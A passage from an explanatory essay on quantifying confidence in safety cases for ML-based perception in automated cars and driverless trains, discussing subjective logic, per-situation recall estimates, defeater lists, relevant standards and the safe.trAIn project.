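If engineers are 100% confident in the two original premises, a standard rule for combining evidence would give them 100% confidence in the conclusion, even though the conclusion does not follow without the premise about labels. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a confidence figure calculated this way can only be an upper bound.

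### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

If a measure is useful but imperfect, the safety case should claim less than the measured figure. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, calculate how much less with subjective logic. This method describes an opinion about a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. After r successes and s failures, they are

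b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Without any data, uncertainty is 1. It shrinks as data accumulate, whether they are good or bad.

Herd and Burton's example is a classifier that must recognise road signs for construction sites, so that an automated car can return control to the driver. It recognised 470 of 480 signs, a recall of 98%. This gives a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004. The lower end of the 95% interval is about 96%, which a cautious developer would use instead of 98%.

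The next step lowers the claim for doubts about the evidence itself. If t is the belief that the evidence deserves trust, the opinion becomes

b′ = t × b, d′ = t × d, u′ = 1 − t × (b + d).

Belief and disbelief both shrink, and uncertainty grows by the total they lose. Herd and Burton derive t from the classifier's calibration, meaning how well its confidence values match its actual success. The calibration was good, so t is 0.995. Uncertainty still rises from 0.004 to about 0.009, as if the testers had seen about 220 signs instead of 480, and the lower limit falls to about 95%.

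The rounded figures of 96% and 95% appear in Fraunhofer IKS's summary of the work, *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*. The paper gives 95.6% and 94%. A recalculation suggests that the paper's limits, which are labelled 95%, belong to a 99% interval.

Herd and Burton then apply a second discount for incomplete coverage of the ODD in the test data. The paper's lower limit falls to 91% with 99% coverage and to 70% with 90% coverage. Few real test sets cover 90% of the combinations of conditions in an ODD, so the method can reduce a good test result to a very low limit.

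The direction of these corrections is sensible, but their size has little justification. The testers compared the classifier's answers with the labels, so its confidence values do not affect the count of 470 correct answers. Poor calibration would be a reason to distrust those confidence values rather than the recall. Similarly, a coverage of 90% does not justify 90% trust in the measured recall. The discount is too large if the missing combinations are harmless, and it may be too small if they include the only situation in which the classifier fails. Herd and Burton acknowledge that empirical work still has to show how well the results match the real statistical uncertainty. Researchers could test this on classifiers whose true recall they know from very large test sets, by checking how often the true value lies inside the interval that the method calculates from a few hundred images.

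A single trust value is not enough for a weakness search. Suppose a developer sets t to 0.85 because the search flagged 85% of the detectors with a planted gap. A search that also flags 85% of the detectors without the gap would get the same t, even though its results give no information about whether a detector has the gap. The developer should first use both rates to calculate how much the chance of a gap falls when the search does not flag a detector. In the umbrella example, the chance fell from 10% to about 2%, or to between 0.4% and 7% once the uncertainty in both rates was included. The safety case could cite the less favourable limit, 7%.

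### A separate estimate for each situation

Herd and Burton's example counts all construction signs equally, whatever the weather. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) instead keeps a separate opinion for each situation, such as fog at dawn or rain at night. The data can come from shadow mode, in which the detector runs in a vehicle but controls nothing. If the situation is uncertain, the program divides the evidence between the possible situations. If rain is 80% likely, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

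They tried the method on YOLOv12, a recent detector, with road scenes from the BDD100K collection. These are the results for people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

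The pooled recall of 65% looks very certain but conceals the result in fog at dawn or dusk, where only 5 of 22 people were found. The 95% interval for that result runs from about 10% to 44%, well below 65%. This suggests that recall is inadequate there, whereas Herd and colleagues treat it as a situation in which recall appears adequate but data are scarce. The interval assumes 22 independent cases, however, and should be much wider if most of these people stood together in two or three images.

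The method can also combine the situations into one opinion, weighted by how often each occurs. For people, the expected recall is again 65%, but the uncertainty is 21 times as high as in the pooled estimate, as if the testers had seen about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. This summary reflects the uncertainty better, but its weights come from the data set, so a manufacturer whose cars drive in a foggier region would need different ones.

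Wrong weather labels can do more damage than Herd and colleagues suggest. When they moved up to half of the evidence from clear days into other situations, the estimates became too optimistic. By their formula, added evidence also lowers the uncertainty of the situation that receives it, although they say that uncertainty stays high in such cases and the method therefore does not become overconfident. If just 1% of the people seen on clear days, about 42, were mislabelled as seen in fog, the fog group's expected recall would rise from 25% to 51% and its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.03.

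Before using real images, Herd and colleagues tested the method on a simulated detector whose failure rates they had set themselves. They set a rate for each of eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day. After 5,000 simulated cycles, the method's estimates had converged towards these rates, but were less certain for the rare combinations.

This confirms the arithmetic, but the test was mild because the simulation satisfied every assumption of the method. Each situation had a constant failure rate, and the program always had the correct label for the situation. A harder test would plant a failure that does not follow the boundaries between situations. Suppose 10% of pedestrians at night wear dark clothes, and the detector misses 80% of them but only 20% of the others. It then misses 26% of pedestrians at night overall. More data makes the estimate of this average more precise but does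 not reveal the weakness. Herd and colleagues name dark clothing at night as an example of this limitation. They could divide the situations more finely, but each added condition multiplies the number of situations and leaves less data for each. In their test data, a truck on a foggy night occurred only once.

### Objections to a calculated confidence

Many safety engineers distrust such calculations altogether. *Safe AI* (2022) warns that the common methods can give implausible results. Lotfi Zadeh's well-known example, adapted here to a detector, uses Dempster's rule for combining evidence. One engineer assigns a 99% probability to glare as the cause of a failure and 1% to a dirty lens. Another assigns 99% to a software fault and 1% to a dirty lens. The rule discards every combination in which the two contradict each other and scales up what remains. The result is 100% confidence in the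 dirty lens, which both engineers considered very unlikely.

Subjective logic offers several rules for different situations, which helps to avoid this particular trap. Its results can still contain assumptions that a reader would not notice. In their own worked example, Herd, Zacchi and Burton calculate the confidence that a traffic-sign function is safe from three inputs. The assumptions about camera and weather hold with an expected probability of 91%. If they hold, the function recognises 98% of construction signs. About what happens if they do not hold, the engineers have no information, which the method represents as 50%. Ordinary probability gives

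0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 = 0.936,

or about 94%. The published result is 98%, as high as if the assumptions were certain. The reason seems to be that the method fills in the missing information with a value derived from the rest of the argument instead of 50%. In effect, the function then counts as equally safe when its assumptions fail, although nobody has offered any evidence for that. The lower limit of the result, about 90%, does reflect the gap, but a reader who looks only at the expected value would never suspect it. The same paper cites a warning by Graydon and Holloway that no formalism can by itself guarantee the confidence it calculates.

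In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) add that existing numerical methods are hard to interpret, depend on subjective judgements and do not scale well, which has limited their use. Their own language lets engineers express confidence in vague but familiar terms, which a program represents as fuzzy sets. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) takes the opposite approach, carrying belief, disbelief and uncertainty through an entire safety argument. It leaves open how to translate the results into levels of confidence that other people understand.

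The main alternative is to list the doubts and answer them one by one. Safety engineers call a doubt that could undermine a claim a defeater. *Safe AI* recommends a systematic search for defeaters and a written record of how the team dealt with each. For the weakness search in the pedestrian example, the list might begin as follows:

| Doubt | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| The search cannot describe the kind of weakness that the detector has | Add the missing attributes, or run a second search that needs no list |
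| The planted gaps were larger than natural ones | Report the sensitivity for smaller gaps |
| The developers tuned the search on the failures used to test it | Repeat the trial with a different failure |
| The test set contains too few people of some kinds | Collect more, or exclude the condition from the ODD |
| The detector has changed since the search | Run the search again |

An assessor can challenge each item in such a list and see which answers are missing. A confidence of 0.936 is much harder to challenge. Assurance 2.0, a method that Herd, Zacchi and Burton describe, requires engineers to argue for a claim, search for doubts about it, and assess the risk from any doubts they could not resolve.

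Herd and Burton describe a method by Goodenough and colleagues that turns the list back into a number by dividing the number of doubts a team has answered by the number it has listed. If the team has answered three out of five, the result is 3/5, but this does not mean 60% confidence. The fraction depends on how the team words its doubts. If it splits one of the answered doubts into four parts, the result rises to 6/8. A team that never thought of an important doubt also scores better than one that wrote it down and couldn't answer it.

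Calculations and lists of doubts work best together, because a calculation can't account for a doubt that nobody has raised. Once a doubt is listed, a calculation may be able to answer it. For example, the sensitivity measured in a trial is a sound answer to the doubt that a search might miss a gap of a certain size.

### What the standards require

Standards leave most of this to the manufacturer. ISO 21448, whose 2022 edition covers road vehicles, addresses hazards that arise even when every part works as designed. Herd, Zacchi and Burton explain that engineers who follow it try to identify as many triggering conditions as possible, make the system safe under them, and keep the number of unknown ones low. This corresponds to Burton and colleagues' requirement that results extrapolate to unknown causes. Counting the triggering conditions found so far does not meet this requirement, because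 the count does not show how many a better search would have found.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. According to Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, the specification addresses unintended behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI components.

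UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is more explicit about evidence. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) summarises the standard as requiring a valid argument to support every claim with evidence, and to support that evidence with factual, objective data. A report that a weakness search found nothing would meet only the first requirement. Results from testing the search on known failures would be a natural way to meet the second.

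AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring learned components, provides argument patterns in GSN. Engineers use them to work out what evidence they have to produce at each stage, from data collection to operation. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* that AMLAS is generic because it does not start from particular weaknesses of AI. The developer therefore has to choose a measure and show that it works for a particular weakness.

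Thomas and Conrad note that EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, mentions artificial intelligence but gives no guidance on when engineers may use it or how to certify it.

### A driverless regional train

The German project safe.trAIn, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025, tried to build a complete safety case for a driverless regional train, which has to detect people and obstacles on open track. The project considered a failure probability of 1% per demand appropriate, meaning that the train may fail to respond correctly in at most 1 of 100 cases where it needs to respond. Human drivers seem to fall far short of that. Thomas and Conrad cite a study in which train drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility.

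The argument has five parts: suitable development processes, redundant components, an understanding of why the system behaves as it does, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring during operation. If one measure is weaker than expected, the others may compensate, unless they share the weakness. For example, a camera-based detector and a monitor that both depend on good light would both be weaker at night.

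Schnitzer and colleagues developed the project's method for gathering evidence. The team lists everything that can go wrong with the AI and breaks each concern down until it is specific enough to measure. "Lack of robustness", for instance, becomes poor performance in heavy rain. For each specific concern, the team writes a pass-or-fail requirement, usually with a threshold for some metric. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds can create false confidence, because it is often unclear how a component's score affects the safety of the whole train. They want safety engineers, AI developers and railway experts to discuss the evidence and record in the safety case why they consider it adequate.

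The project team also asked how many metrics are enough. *safe.trAIn*, the final report by Weiß, Drabek and colleagues on Fraunhofer's part of the project, describes how the team sorted the available metrics by the property they address and counted metrics with similar principles only once. The team found no established way to decide whether a set of metrics is sufficient for a property. One idea was to check whether the metrics cover all the evidence the GSN diagram calls for, but this requires a complete and good diagram. The other was to derive the necessary metrics from standards, which turned out to be too abstract.

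One of the metrics, called "semantic performance discrepancy", was the systematic weakness detector of Gannamaneni and colleagues. The project did more to validate it than is usual. The team compared it with three other search tools on the CelebA faces and had people check CLIP's labels. Weiß and colleagues warn that poor labels can make the tool report weaknesses that do not exist. In Burton and colleagues' terms, these checks are evidence of the tool's ability to discover faults and of the relevance of its results. They do not include a trial on pedestrian detectors with known weaknesses, which would have the most direct bearing on the train.

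Weiß and colleagues also make a reasoning mistake that matters in a safety case. To improve the labels, they discarded those for which CLIP had low confidence. The remaining labels were more accurate, but the method identified fewer of the people with a given attribute. They consider this acceptable because false positives are easier to tolerate than false negatives in a safety assessment. But identifying fewer people means more false negatives, so that principle counts against the trade-off. If CLIP has low confidence mainly for people in poor light, the discarded labels may belong to the people the detector misses.

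Another metric, "visual inspection coverage", is the time an expert spends examining the network's results with an analysis tool called ScrutinAI. A target for this, such as 40 hours, is easy to set and verify, but meeting it doesn't show how well the inspection reveals the detector's weaknesses. The project could test this by giving experts detectors with known weaknesses and counting how many they have found after 10, 20 and 40 hours.
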